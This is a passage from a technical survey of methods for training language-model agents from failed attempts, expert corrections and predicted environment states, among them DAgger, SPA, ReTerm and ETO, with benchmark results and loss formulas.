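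Keeping only the best attempt may have removed much of what prediction could teach about constraints, since better attempts probably contain fewer errors. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a robot has to put two phones on a bed. It picks up one phone, walks to the bed, walks back to the desk without putting the phone down, and tries to take the second one. The response is "Nothing happens." It gets the same result when it tries to put the first phone on the bed while standing at the desk. Those two steps show a carrying limit and a proximity rule, neither of which a competent expert would ever run into. But the next step, in which the robot successfully puts the phone on the desk, became the training example instead.

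The two results are compatible. Prediction seems to help when it covers many alternatives at each state and is followed by cloning. It mostly didn't help when the agent predicted only a sparse sample of its own steps and went straight on to GRPO. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

### Learning a puzzle's rules before playing for reward

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from the same month as Early Experience, found large gains without any expert data. It used Sokoban, a small Sudoku and FrozenLake, a grid where the player has to avoid holes and may slip in an unintended direction. Its method, SPA (Self-Experience Agent), addresses a problem with reinforcement learning in unfamiliar environments. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on Sokoban with reinforcement learning, its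 pass@1 rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its pass@8 fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model got better at one way of playing and lost others that sometimes worked.

SPA has three stages:

- The team adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the grid of symbols that the model sees.
- The model plays by itself, and before each move it writes down the current state and the state it expects. The team replaces both with the true states from the simulator and trains the model on the corrected records.
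- Ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO follows.

| Success of Qwen2.5-1.5B (pass@1) | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| PPO with coordinates | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

How much of the gain comes from prediction depends on the game. In Sokoban, the coordinates account for 27 of the 34 points. They help the model locate the boxes, which is a more basic problem than learning the rules. In FrozenLake, most of the gain comes from training on the model's corrected experience.

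The recorded states had to be accurate. When Chen and colleagues trained on states the model had written, without correcting them, Sokoban success after PPO was 39.2%, well below the 52.7% from coordinates and PPO alone. One pass through the corrected data also left success below that baseline, at 29.2%, and five passes raised it to 59.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be chance.

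The method also depends on a simulator that reveals its true state, which a real website or kitchen doesn't do. And the training didn't help the model with a different game. After SPA training on Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 17.2% before any training.

### Why did random moves make worse data?

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the model's own moves with random ones. After five passes through this data and then PPO, the success rate on Sokoban was 20.2%, compared with 59.8% using the model's own moves. They conclude that the experience has to come from a policy that already has some ability to play.

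One plausible reason is that a player moving at random spends much of its time bumping into walls, or pushes the box into a corner early on, so the records contain little about the states that matter for winning.

But the experiment changed two other things. SPA's training loss covers the moves in the records as well as the predicted states, so the model learned to copy random moves. The experiment also replaced the model's reasoning with one fixed sentence, "I will push the box to the target", which had nothing to do with the move that followed. Either change could have damaged the model even if random moves were perfectly informative about the rules.

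In the ALFWorld experiments from Early Experience, the alternative actions were random too, but success went up. The agent tried them from states that an expert had reached, and the prediction loss didn't train the model to choose them. These results suggest that randomness isn't the main problem, and that random actions may be good enough for learning what actions do, as long as the agent tries them in useful states and doesn't imitate them.

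### Which wrong predictions do damage?

Predictions can also replace the environment. A model that has learned to imitate an online shop can generate pages for an agent to practise on, which saves slow or costly interactions with the real shop. But the agent then also trains on the model's mistakes. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, studied the effects of such mistakes using WebShop. They trained the agent with GRPO, and the simulated shop also judged whether each purchase met the request. After 150 updates, an agent trained in the real WebShop succeeded on 63.5% of the test tasks, compared with 56.5% for one trained in the simulation.

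Most of the simulation's errors made no difference to the reward. Mao and colleagues took 512 simulated attempts and repeated their actions in the real WebShop. In 456 of them, the options the agent could click differed from those in the simulation, but the verdict on success changed in only 11.

Some wrong verdicts do more damage than others because GRPO scores attempts relative to each other. In the earlier example of four attempts, the one success scored +1.73. If that success is false, all four scores should have been zero, and training strongly encourages a purchase that doesn't work. Wrongly passing all four attempts does less damage, because every score is then zero, as it would be if the simulation had correctly failed them all.

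In a larger sample of 9,216 attempts from nine stages of training, the simulation's verdict was wrong for 4.4% to 14.0% of attempts, depending on the stage. Most of these errors were false successes, and correcting those alone removed 72% to 90% of the distortion in the scores. As the agent trained purely in the simulation, it learned to make purchases that succeeded only there. False successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts at update 30 to 131 at update 75, while false failures stayed around 10.

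A predictor trained mostly on successes tends to predict that actions will work, and an agent rewarded by those predictions will drift towards the cases where they are wrong. This pattern isn't universal, though, since false failures outnumbered false successes by 97 to 45 in ALFWorld.

Mao and colleagues used these findings to choose which attempts to check in the real shop when they could check only a quarter of the groups. A lightweight classifier estimates each attempt's chance of real success, and the method checks the groups whose scores would probably change most if checked. An agent already trained in the simulation reached 61.0% on 200 test tasks after further training with this method, compared with 53.5% with random checks.

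The evidence for the method is weaker than that comparison suggests. In the one comparison the team fixed in advance, on 500 new tasks, the method scored 66.4% and random checks scored 64.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points. Many of the tasks involve the same products, and one product gave the method a net gain of 14 tasks, more than its overall net gain of 10. An interval that allows for the shared products runs from −3.72 to 8.89 points. Both intervals include zero, although in a separate set of runs the method beat random checks with all three random seeds.

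A more accurate classifier didn't help. Mao and colleagues compared the classifier trained on 2,048 examples, which was right 74% of the time, with a neural network that was right 91% of the time. Agents trained with the less accurate classifier did better on both test sets, by 2.5 and 6.8 points. Each classifier was used in only one training run, but in an offline test of seven classifiers, accuracy also had no consistent link to how well they chose what to check.

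### Why better prediction may not mean better action

The study of simulated shops doesn't test Early Experience, which uses predictions only as training exercises. But the same mismatch affects both, because a prediction loss counts every word of the next observation, while the agent's choice may depend on only one of them.

Suppose an observation has 50 tokens. One shows whether the robot picked up the glass, and the other 49 describe the kitchen.

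| | Probability of each scenery token | Probability of the decisive token | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5.86 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.99 | 6.27 |

Model A has the lower loss because it describes furniture slightly better than Model B, but only Model B has learned the constraint that determines whether the grab will work. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem on SearchQA, where predicting the full text of retrieved documents worked poorly because much of it was irrelevant to the search. They had the model predict summaries instead, and did the same for web pages. Summaries help only if they keep the relevant details.

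An agent that predicts the next state perfectly must still work out which action to take. A Sokoban player can know exactly where each push will move a box and still have no plan for solving the puzzle. In SPA, training on the corrected records at first cut Sokoban success from 16.3% to 8.3%, and the benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning. During that stage, the share of next states that the model predicted correctly rose from 32% to about 47% and then levelled off. Its success at the puzzles kept rising, even though it still predicted more than half of the next states incorrectly.

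In TravelPlanner, the training text stated the budget constraint outright, but learning to predict it didn't make the two Llama models any better at staying within the customer's limits. They had to predict, for example, that a flight cost $474 and left $1,226 of the budget. After this training, both models produced more acceptable itineraries overall, mainly because they broke fewer common-sense rules. But the share of plans that met all of the customer's explicit requirements, such as the budget, fell from 46.7% to 42.2% for the larger model and from 46.1% to 42.8% for the smaller. These drops, of eight and six plans out of 180, may be chance. Reflection, which trained the models to use such facts when choosing an action, raised the two figures to 51.1% and 52.2%.

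## What if an expert takes over after the agent has gone wrong?

Early Experience lets an agent take one step off the expert's path and then returns it to that path. An agent working alone can stray much further. It may be standing at the fridge with both hands full, or be thirty commands into a software repair that went wrong at the third. One way to get training data from these situations is to let the agent go wrong and then ask an expert what to do next.

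### DAgger

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, works in rounds:

1. Collect expert trajectories and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the policy act by itself, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
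5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also choose some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that this often works best when the expert acts only in the first round.

They prove that one of the resulting policies, π̂, satisfies

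J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

if the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT. As before, J is the total cost, T the number of steps and u the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states from all N rounds, and O(1) is a remainder that doesn't grow with T.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that retraining on all the data keeps the policies' average error rate close to ε_N, where each policy's error is measured in the states it reaches itself. At least one policy must do at least as well as the average.

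For the second part, suppose the policy acts for t steps and the expert then finishes the task. Compared with handing over one step earlier, this changes a single action, which adds at most u to the cost, and only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step. Moving the hand-over from the first step to the last, one step at a time, adds at most uTε in total.

The cost therefore grows in proportion to T, compared with T² for plain cloning, as long as u stays small. This recoverability condition holds if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, which isn't the case in Sokoban.

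The guarantee depends on two other conditions. Some policy must be able to match the expert in states the agent reaches after mistakes as well as in those the expert reaches, or ε_N will be large. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so DAgger is well motivated for language models but has no strict guarantee.

### The right action without the reason

When the robot is at the fridge with full hands, DAgger adds one training pair, in which the robot's next action is *walk to sink*. The robot now has an example for a state that no expert trajectory contained. But DAgger still uses the cloning loss, which doesn't account for the two-object limit.

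During data collection, the simulator rejected the robot's attempt to grab the milk, which was evidence of that limit. DAgger stores the state and the expert's answer but doesn't use the result of the agent's own action. A language-model agent does better because the rejection stays in its prompt, so it can learn to respond to that message by going to the sink. Unlike E2CL, however, DAgger still doesn't train the agent to predict the rejection.

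This makes little difference while the agent keeps encountering states like the ones the expert labelled. But when the agent is in a different home, standing at a bookshelf with both hands full, it has to generalise from the expert's answers without knowing which fact about the fridge made them right.

### Disturbing the expert instead

DAgger also has practical drawbacks, which Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) describe in *DART*. People find it tedious to correct a robot's choices after the fact, a physical robot may have to enter dangerous states, and retraining in every round takes a lot of computation. They instead add random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The noise pushes the robot off course and the expert steers it back, so the recording shows a recovery even though the robot's own policy was never in control.

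The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make. DART estimates them as follows:

- Record some demonstrations with an initial level of noise and train a policy on them.
- In each recorded state, compare the policy's command with the expert's, and calculate the covariance matrix Σ̂ of the differences.
- Rescale this matrix to match α, a guess at the final policy's total error over a task, and use the result as the noise for the next batch.

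For Gaussian noise, the rescaled matrix is α/(T · tr Σ̂) × Σ̂, where T is the number of steps in the task and tr Σ̂ is the sum of the error variances. Suppose a robot has two motors with error variances of 0.03 and 0.01, and a task takes 100 steps. If α is 8, the scaling factor is 8/(100 × 0.04) = 2, so the next batch uses noise variances of 0.06 and 0.02. The noise disturbs the first motor more because the policy is worse at controlling it.

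In simulated walking tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger, and on the most complex body, a humanoid, it took as little as a third of the computing time. During data collection, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. Four people used DART to teach a real robot to reach objects behind clutter, and the robot did 62% better on average than with plain cloning.

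Laskey and colleagues also prove that noise brings the demonstrations closer to the robot's own behaviour, but this result is weak. When a consistent expert demonstrates without noise, their measure of the mismatch is infinite if the robot makes any error, so any amount of Gaussian noise counts as an improvement. The proof also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may be false for people.

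Adding noise to the expert's actions works better for motor commands than for household commands, because a motor command is a number that can be changed slightly, while replacing *walk to sink* with *grab glass* isn't a small change. An experimenter could occasionally replace the expert's choice with a random action. Some of these actions would reveal constraints, but few would be mistakes that a trained agent actually makes.

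### Which failure should a robot's teacher correct?

Later robot research has mostly studied when to call the expert, for example when the policy is uncertain or its situation looks unfamiliar. *DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana, 2026) adds the choice of which failure to correct and where the demonstration should begin. If the expert simply takes over when called, ten demonstrations may all correct the same common mistake. They may also teach the robot to recover from trouble it could have learned to avoid.

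DISEIL marks each failed run at the first point where the policy's loss stays high for several steps. It groups the failures by the position of the robot and the object, then picks a large and serious group that it hasn't recently corrected. A language model writes a request for a demonstration, and a program checks the request against known constraints, such as what the arm can reach. The designers supply these constraints, so the robot doesn't have to discover them.

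With 20 new demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest average success rate in all ten test settings, though it tied for first in one. It beat the best competing method by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The choice of alarm sometimes made a much larger difference. When a simulated arm had to wipe a surface using camera images, success rates ranged from 69% to 84% with four older alarms and reached 88.6% with a newer one based on the policy's loss. DISEIL, which also uses the loss-based alarm, reached 92.3%.

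All the tasks were simulated, and a person served as the expert only on a five-by-five grid. The competing methods also call the expert after trouble starts, so the comparison can't show whether corrections help the agent more than the same number of ordinary demonstrations. The best evidence on that question comes from software agents.

### Handing over halfway through a repair

DAgger's single-step labels don't suit software agents well, because tests can't check whether a single command in the middle of a repair was right, and the expert's action at one step may not fit with the student's next action. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the expert instead takes over from the student and finishes the task.

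The student model starts the repair, and at a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over with the same files and history. The team rewrites the history into the expert's usual format and doesn't tell the expert that another model wrote the first part. If the student submits its repair before the swap, the team discards the run.

In one run, the student had to find out why a tool for checking configuration files ignored a list of file patterns. It spent 29 turns rereading the same few files. Twice it requested lines past the end of a file, and the editor returned an error message with the file's length. The expert then took over with those messages in its prompt and requested only lines that existed. It found that the tool accepted a string but not a list, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and fixed the code.

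The team keeps a run only if the repaired code passes all its tests. It also removes runs in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row. (Oddly, the student in the example reads files more than 20 times in a row, so the second rule as written should have removed it.)

Training uses the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t), with the sum running over turns t ≥ k,

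where k is the turn at which the expert took over and h_t is everything that happened before turn t. The student's mistakes are therefore in the prompt, but training doesn't reward the model for reproducing them. This is called masking.

### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. On its own, the student solved 36% of the training problems, and 62.3% of the runs that switched to the expert succeeded. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems checked by people.

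| Further training | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0% |
| With corrected runs, but without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |
| With corrected runs, but without masking | 31.8% |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because they use nearly the same amount of data. Replacing about a third of the expert trajectories with corrected runs raised success by four points, or 20 problems. The standard error of that difference is about three points if each problem counts as an independent trial, so chance could explain the gain. A smaller student, with 7 billion parameters and trained with a different expert, also gained more from corrections than from expert trajectories, which makes a real benefit more likely.

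The absolute scores mean less than they once did. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). These faults don't easily explain why one version of the student outscores another, since every version started from the same model and was scored on the same tests. Comparisons between research teams are less reliable. A rival model's published score was 40.2%, but it scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it, a gap about as large as the benefit of corrections.

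The mix did better than either kind of data alone in the team's early experiments. One possible reason is that most corrected runs begin after a poor start, so they contain few examples of how to start well.

Corrections also don't seem to have eliminated the kind of looping shown in the example. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs, and its percentages imply that the student got stuck in a loop on about 40 problems before further training, about 28 after training on expert trajectories, and about 29 after training on the best mix. The extra successes from the best mix must therefore have come from something other than reduced looping.

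### Why the student's own steps do harm

Without masking, the 32-billion-parameter student gained almost nothing, and this eight-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Tests pass or fail a run as a whole, so if an expert takes over at turn 30 and completes the repair, the run passes. Training on all of it then makes the student more likely to repeat the 29 turns of aimless reading as well as the solution.

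That can't be the whole explanation, because the student's score fell sharply when the team trained it on its own successful, unassisted runs. But masking made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter student, which solved 17% of problems on a smaller benchmark either way. It isn't clear why the larger model was more sensitive.

Even among the corrected runs, passing the tests did not reliably indicate quality. Only 3.6% of the larger student's runs broke the rules against repetition, but including them in training lowered its score by 3.6 points. For the smaller student, 8.5% of the runs broke the rules, and including them lowered its score by six points, leaving it worse than before the extra training. Some problems are easy enough to solve despite long loops, and each loop adds many nearly identical actions to the training loss.

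### Measuring the drift

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far a cloned student drifts from its expert. They ran two students, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the expert 50 times each on ten problems. Both students had trained on the expert's trajectories. At every turn, an embedding model converted the whole history into 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories had similar numbers.

The team then used the Fréchet distance between two bell curves to compare the student's histories with the expert's at the same turn. In one dimension, the squared distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ and σ are each curve's mean and standard deviation. It is zero only if the curves are identical.

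The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Each comparison used only ten runs per model, which is very few for fitting a curve in 4,096 dimensions. But the distance between two random sets of expert runs, calculated the same way, stayed very low, so the drift is probably real.

It is harder to tell how much of the drift matters. The history includes the student's own wording, so two agents could make identical repairs and still drift apart on this measure. In another test, training on runs with early, middle and late hand-overs gave success rates of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% respectively. We would expect this order if the most distant states were the most useful, but the largest difference is only eight problems.

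### Advice that a student can't follow

A correction is only useful if the expert knows how to recover, which can be harder than doing the task properly. If a robot puts the wrong object in the microwave, for example, the expert has to take it out before heating the mug. LEAP, the method in *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025), makes recovery easier by showing the teacher information that the student never sees. The teacher, GPT-4o, reviews the failed runs of an 8-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o is given the location of every object in ALFWorld and the features the product must have in WebShop.

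The student starts as a behaviour clone and gives a reason before each action. The teacher corrects the reason and the action where needed, and the student trains on the results over several rounds, as in DAgger. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the student's success rate rose from 65.7% to 91.0% after one round, fell to 83.6% after the next and ended at 91.8%. GPT-4o's success rate without the hidden information was also 65.7%.

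Advice can also be harmful when it relies on information the student doesn't have. Suppose the task is to put two kettles in a cabinet, and the teacher knows that one is on the fourth stove burner. It could tell the student to go straight there because that is where the kettle is, but a student that copies this reasoning learns to claim knowledge it doesn't have. It would be better to say that kettles are often on stoves, which leads to the same action for a reason the student can use next time.

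Choudhury and Sodhi tested five teacher prompts, ranging from no use of the hidden information to free use of it. After one round, the agent's success rate was 73.1% with no use, 91.0% with moderate use and 5.2% with free use. The clone succeeded 65.7% of the time without any advice, so advice from the teacher with free use made the agent much worse.

Their guarantee makes the trade-off explicit:

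J(π)/T ≥ J(π_E)/T − H(ε + γ).

J is a reward, so higher is better, and π_E is the teacher. H plays the same role as u in DAgger's guarantee, and γ shrinks with more rounds. The important term is ε, the smallest possible gap between the actions of the teacher, which has the hidden information, and those of a student without it. A better-informed teacher may have a higher J(π_E) but also a larger ε.

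The hidden information wasn't enough by itself. A student trained on whole-task demonstrations from the same kind of teacher, instead of on corrections, succeeded only 42.5% of the time. When it did succeed, it took 8.4 actions on average, compared with 10.1 for the corrected student. But its training data contained no failed searches, and it could get stuck visiting the same place repeatedly.

Most of LEAP's gains in ALFWorld came from better searching, which has little to do with preconditions. Tasks with two objects may be an exception. The teacher's instructions include the rule that an agent can't carry more than one item, and success on these tasks rose from 6 out of 17 to 16 out of 17 after one round. But the student could see a list of permitted actions at each step, so it didn't need to learn the limit itself. It may have learned to plan around the limit, or just to find the second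 object sooner.

### Going back to a saved failure

On a command line, mistakes leave behind things like half-written files and programs that are still running. An expert can show how to repair the damage only if it starts from the same state. Tian and colleagues tried to recreate such states by rerunning the agent's commands, but this often failed. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by running each task in a virtual machine and saving a complete snapshot when the agent stops.

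If the agent has failed, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continues from the snapshot. It receives the task, the agent's history and the fact that the attempt failed, but not the hidden test results. It is instructed to inspect what the agent left behind, work out what went wrong, and decide what to keep, repair or discard. The team keeps a recovery only if it passes the tests, follows the task's rules and doesn't pointlessly repeat failed commands.

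This produced about 10,000 recoveries. The student, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, trained on 6,000 of them. As in Lauffer and colleagues' method, the loss was computed only on the teacher's part. The team used the tasks from the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

The second stage has no teacher. The student attempts each task 16 times, and if any attempts fail, the program saves the end state of one failed attempt. The student later tries 16 times to recover from that state, and GRPO scores these tries against each other. Each update combines eight groups of ordinary attempts with two groups of recoveries. A queue supplies the newest failures first and drops the oldest, so that the student trains on mistakes it still makes.

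| Version | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 20.2% |
| Trained on the teacher's recoveries | 25.8% |
| With ordinary GRPO | 28.0% |
| With GRPO that includes recoveries | 34.8% |

The final step in the table is a gain of about six of the test's 89 tasks, which could be luck. The total gain of 13 tasks is more convincing. The model also improved from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and it kept an advantage of 6.7 to 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench when the team connected it to the command line through three other programs.

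Xie and colleagues didn't compare the recoveries with an equal number of teacher trajectories from a clean start, so their results don't show how much the failed states contributed. Some of the benefit must be more general than knowledge of a command line, because the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition, which involves no environment, rose from 73.3% to 93.3%.

### Which errors can the agent recover from?

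The team sorted errors on Terminal-Bench into five types: poor planning, misused commands, faulty code, inadequate checking, and wasted time or resources. A language model judged whether the agent had recovered from each error, and people checked its judgements. Practice at recovery raised the recovery rate for every type, compared with both the original model and ordinary GRPO. But the rate was still 32% or lower for every type except misused commands.

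This exception fits the rest of the evidence on feedback. A command line rejects an invalid command and usually reports why, but it runs a bad plan without reporting an error. The rates aren't perfectly comparable, because each model had to recover from its own errors, and a model that makes fewer mistakes may be left with the harder ones.

In one of the team's examples, both trained models start from the same failure. They must run a virtual machine reachable through port 2222, but an earlier launch still occupies that port, so every new launch fails with a message that the forwarding rule could not be set up. The model trained with ordinary GRPO changes the processor and display settings and gets the same message. The model trained with recovery practice finds the old process, stops it and launches the machine successfully.

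The constraint here is that the port must already be free. An expert who launches the machine correctly the first time would never run into this constraint.

### Invented mistakes and real ones

Researchers can also create failures by planting errors in otherwise good runs, which takes less work than waiting for an agent to fail. Xie and colleagues describe one such method, TermiGen, and argue that planted errors may differ from those an agent really makes. TermiGen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 19.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 34.8% for ReTerm. But ReTerm's model already scored 20.2% before this training, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of error.

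A better test of whose mistakes an expert should repair comes from chip design. Engineers check a design by simulating it with a test program and measuring coverage, the share of the design that the program exercises. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write these programs, with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. In one comparison, the teacher improved either its own drafts or the student's. With the same number of examples and simulator runs, the student learned more from repairs to the student's drafts.

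Repairing the drafts with the lowest coverage led to better results than repairing the best ones, middling ones or a random selection. The team kept a repair only if it raised coverage by a set amount, so a bad draft could be worth learning from even if the repaired program wasn't perfect.

Training the latest version of the student on each new batch in turn worked better than training one model on all the batches together, as DAgger does. This is probably because old mistakes become less relevant as the student improves.

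The student eventually met the coverage target on 69.2% of designs, up from 28.4% at the start and above its teacher's 63.9%. By the last stage, it could repair its own drafts nearly as well as the teacher could, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained it on those repairs instead. They still used the simulator to select which repairs to keep, but the corrections no longer came from an expert.

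## What can an agent learn from failed attempts without a teacher's correction?

Without a teacher to point out the mistake in a failed attempt, an agent has only the record of what it did and, usually, a score at the end. A low score shows that something went wrong, but not which action was responsible or which constraint it broke. An error message helps narrow down the cause, but many actions that ruin an attempt don't produce one.

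### One bad push and nine good moves

Suppose a Sokoban puzzle has a red box and a blue box. The agent's first move pushes the red box into a corner with no target, and because boxes can't be pulled, the puzzle can no longer be solved. The next nine moves take the blue box to its target as a perfect player would. All ten moves are legal, but the attempt scores 0.

If one of the agent's four attempts succeeded, GRPO gives this failed attempt a score of −0.58 and applies it equally to all ten moves, so it penalizes the nine good moves as much as the bad one.

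Averaging over attempts can correct this. Suppose all four attempts contain the same nine moves, and the successful one differs only in how it handles the red box. The nine moves then receive +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which cancels out, while the bad push receives only penalties. But this correction works only if the model treats the nine moves as the same whether or not the red box is stuck, and at least one attempt succeeds. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, trained agents on ALFWorld with eight attempts per task. In 59% to 64% of the groups, all eight attempts had the same outcome, so there was no difference for GRPO to compare.

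Finding the bad step directly is hard, even with the whole record. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) counts a step as contributing to a failure if the action was wrong given the task and the steps before it, nothing later corrected it, and it helped cause the failure. The push into the corner therefore counts, but a rejected grab doesn't if the robot recovers from it. People can label such steps, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that this is expensive and the labels are often ambiguous, since a record may contain hundreds of steps.

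Strong models don't reliably find the step where an attempt went wrong either. In tests in *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 identified the exact step in 38.8% of one set of failures and 18.9% of a harder set. FALAT's method, which follows the dependencies between steps, did so in 46.0% and 29.1%. Its wrong answers on the harder set were usually close to the right step.

### Comparing whole attempts

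*Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels each attempt as a success or a failure, without trying to locate the error. The label is an instruction in the prompt to answer the question "correctly" or "incorrectly", and during testing the instruction is always "correctly". On arithmetic problems with a calculator, adding GPT-3.5's failures to 2,000 successes raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 55.9% to 64.6%. Adding the same failures without labels gave 63.4%, so the labels contributed little of the gain. A failed solution may still contain many sound steps, such as a properly written call to the calculator.

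Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which contrasts failures with successes. A behaviour clone attempts each training task, and the method pairs each failure with the expert's trajectory for the same task. Training then uses direct preference optimisation. If u is the task, e_w the better attempt, e_l the worse one and π_ref the policy before this round of training, the loss for a pair is

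L = − log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(e_w|u) / π_ref(e_w|u)) − log(π_θ(e_l|u) / π_ref(e_l|u)) ] ).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. The loss falls as the better attempt becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

An attempt's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. If two attempts begin with identical actions and observations, those terms cancel, and the loss compares only what follows. It therefore locates a mistake on the ninth action fairly well when the first eight are shared. If the mistake is on the first action, nothing cancels, and the loss also penalizes the nine good actions that follow. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the agent as wrong from the start.

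The method still raised Llama-2-7B's average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. But scores began to fall in the third round on both benchmarks and in the second on ALFWorld. Without the cloning stage, the method lowered the untrained model's WebShop reward from 17.9 to 12.5.

Song and colleagues also tried to locate errors more precisely. They followed the expert up to some step, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With unchanged settings, training on these single-action pairs cut the WebShop reward to 8.3. Much gentler settings gave 62.8, about the same as cloning. They suspect that the final reward estimated the action's quality poorly. If so, marking the wrong action as an error did more harm than leaving the error's location vague.

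### Failures that come close to success

Another way to sharpen the contrast is to train on more plausible failures. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible wrong answers are far more effective in training than other wrong answers. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, apply this idea by training a second agent to produce such failures. The second agent learns to prefer the better of two failed attempts, so the environment must give partial scores. The main agent then trains on comparisons between expert trajectories and both agents' failures, and between the failures themselves.

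One ScienceWorld task is to grow a lemon. In ETO's failed attempts, the agent puts seeds straight into pots of water and then waits or issues invalid actions. The failure agent collects soil, fills the pots, plants the seeds and manages the pollination, and goes wrong only at the last action. Comparing that attempt with a successful one involves far less irrelevant material.

With Llama-2-7B, the method beat ETO by 3.7 to 6.5 points on four test sets, an average gain of about 4.7 points. The paper gives 5.8, but its average for the new method doesn't match the four scores. To test whether the benefit came merely from having two agents, Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with one trained towards success. The WebShop reward fell from 66.7 to 62.8, about the same as ETO's 63.0.

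### Restarting partway through a failure

*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) narrows down where an expert went wrong by restarting the agent from points along the expert's failed attempt. Suppose the expert failed after ten steps, but the agent completes the task when it starts from the state after step 4. The first four steps can't have made the task impossible, and they may have brought the agent somewhere it couldn't have reached alone. If the agent then never succeeds from the state after step 5, the fifth step may be the mistake. This conclusion is weaker than the first, because the agent may just not be good enough to finish from there.

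The method solved 62.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 53.6% for the best competing method. A model trained to copy all of the expert's attempts, including the failures, scored 37.2%, while one trained on only the successes scored 46.4%. The failures contained useful information, but the model that copied them in full also learned their errors.

### Going back with advice

A restart needs someone or something to choose the step. Ge and colleagues let the agent choose. Their method, LEAFE, against which they tested their version of Early Experience, first collects retries:

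1. The agent attempts a task. Every few steps, or as soon as the attempt fails, it reads the history, names an earlier step τ where it went off course, and writes a short piece of advice e.
2. A program resets the environment and replays the actions that came before τ.
3. With the advice in its prompt, the agent chooses a new action at step τ and carries on from there.
4. Later reflections join a queue, so that one attempt can branch into a tree of retries until the budget runs out.

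In the Sokoban example, the agent might go back to the first move with the advice that a box in a corner can never come out. It could then walk around the red box and push it from another side.

The second stage trains the agent to do this without the advice. Let q be the task, h_τ the history up to step τ, and a′_τ the new action. The main loss is

L_cf = − Σ log π_θ(a′_τ | h_τ, q).

The advice e helped to produce a′_τ but is missing from the formula, so the model has to learn to make the better choice from the history alone. To keep the model from losing skills it already has, a second loss rehearses actions from a random fifth of the successful attempts:

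L_reh = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t, q).

The total is L_cf + β·L_reh, where β is now the weight on rehearsal.

The history in L_cf stops just before the mistake, so the loss mainly trains the agent not to push the box into the corner. Ge and colleagues describe the result as an ability to recover, but the loss trains recovery only when h_τ already contains an earlier error. The advice may state the constraint explicitly, but neither loss trains the model to reproduce it. Early Experience's reflection method trains the model on the explanation as well as the action.

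The quality of the new actions is also uncertain, because the published pseudocode stores every action the agent took with advice, whether or not the retry succeeded. Bad advice could therefore enter the training data, although the rehearsal examples all come from successes.

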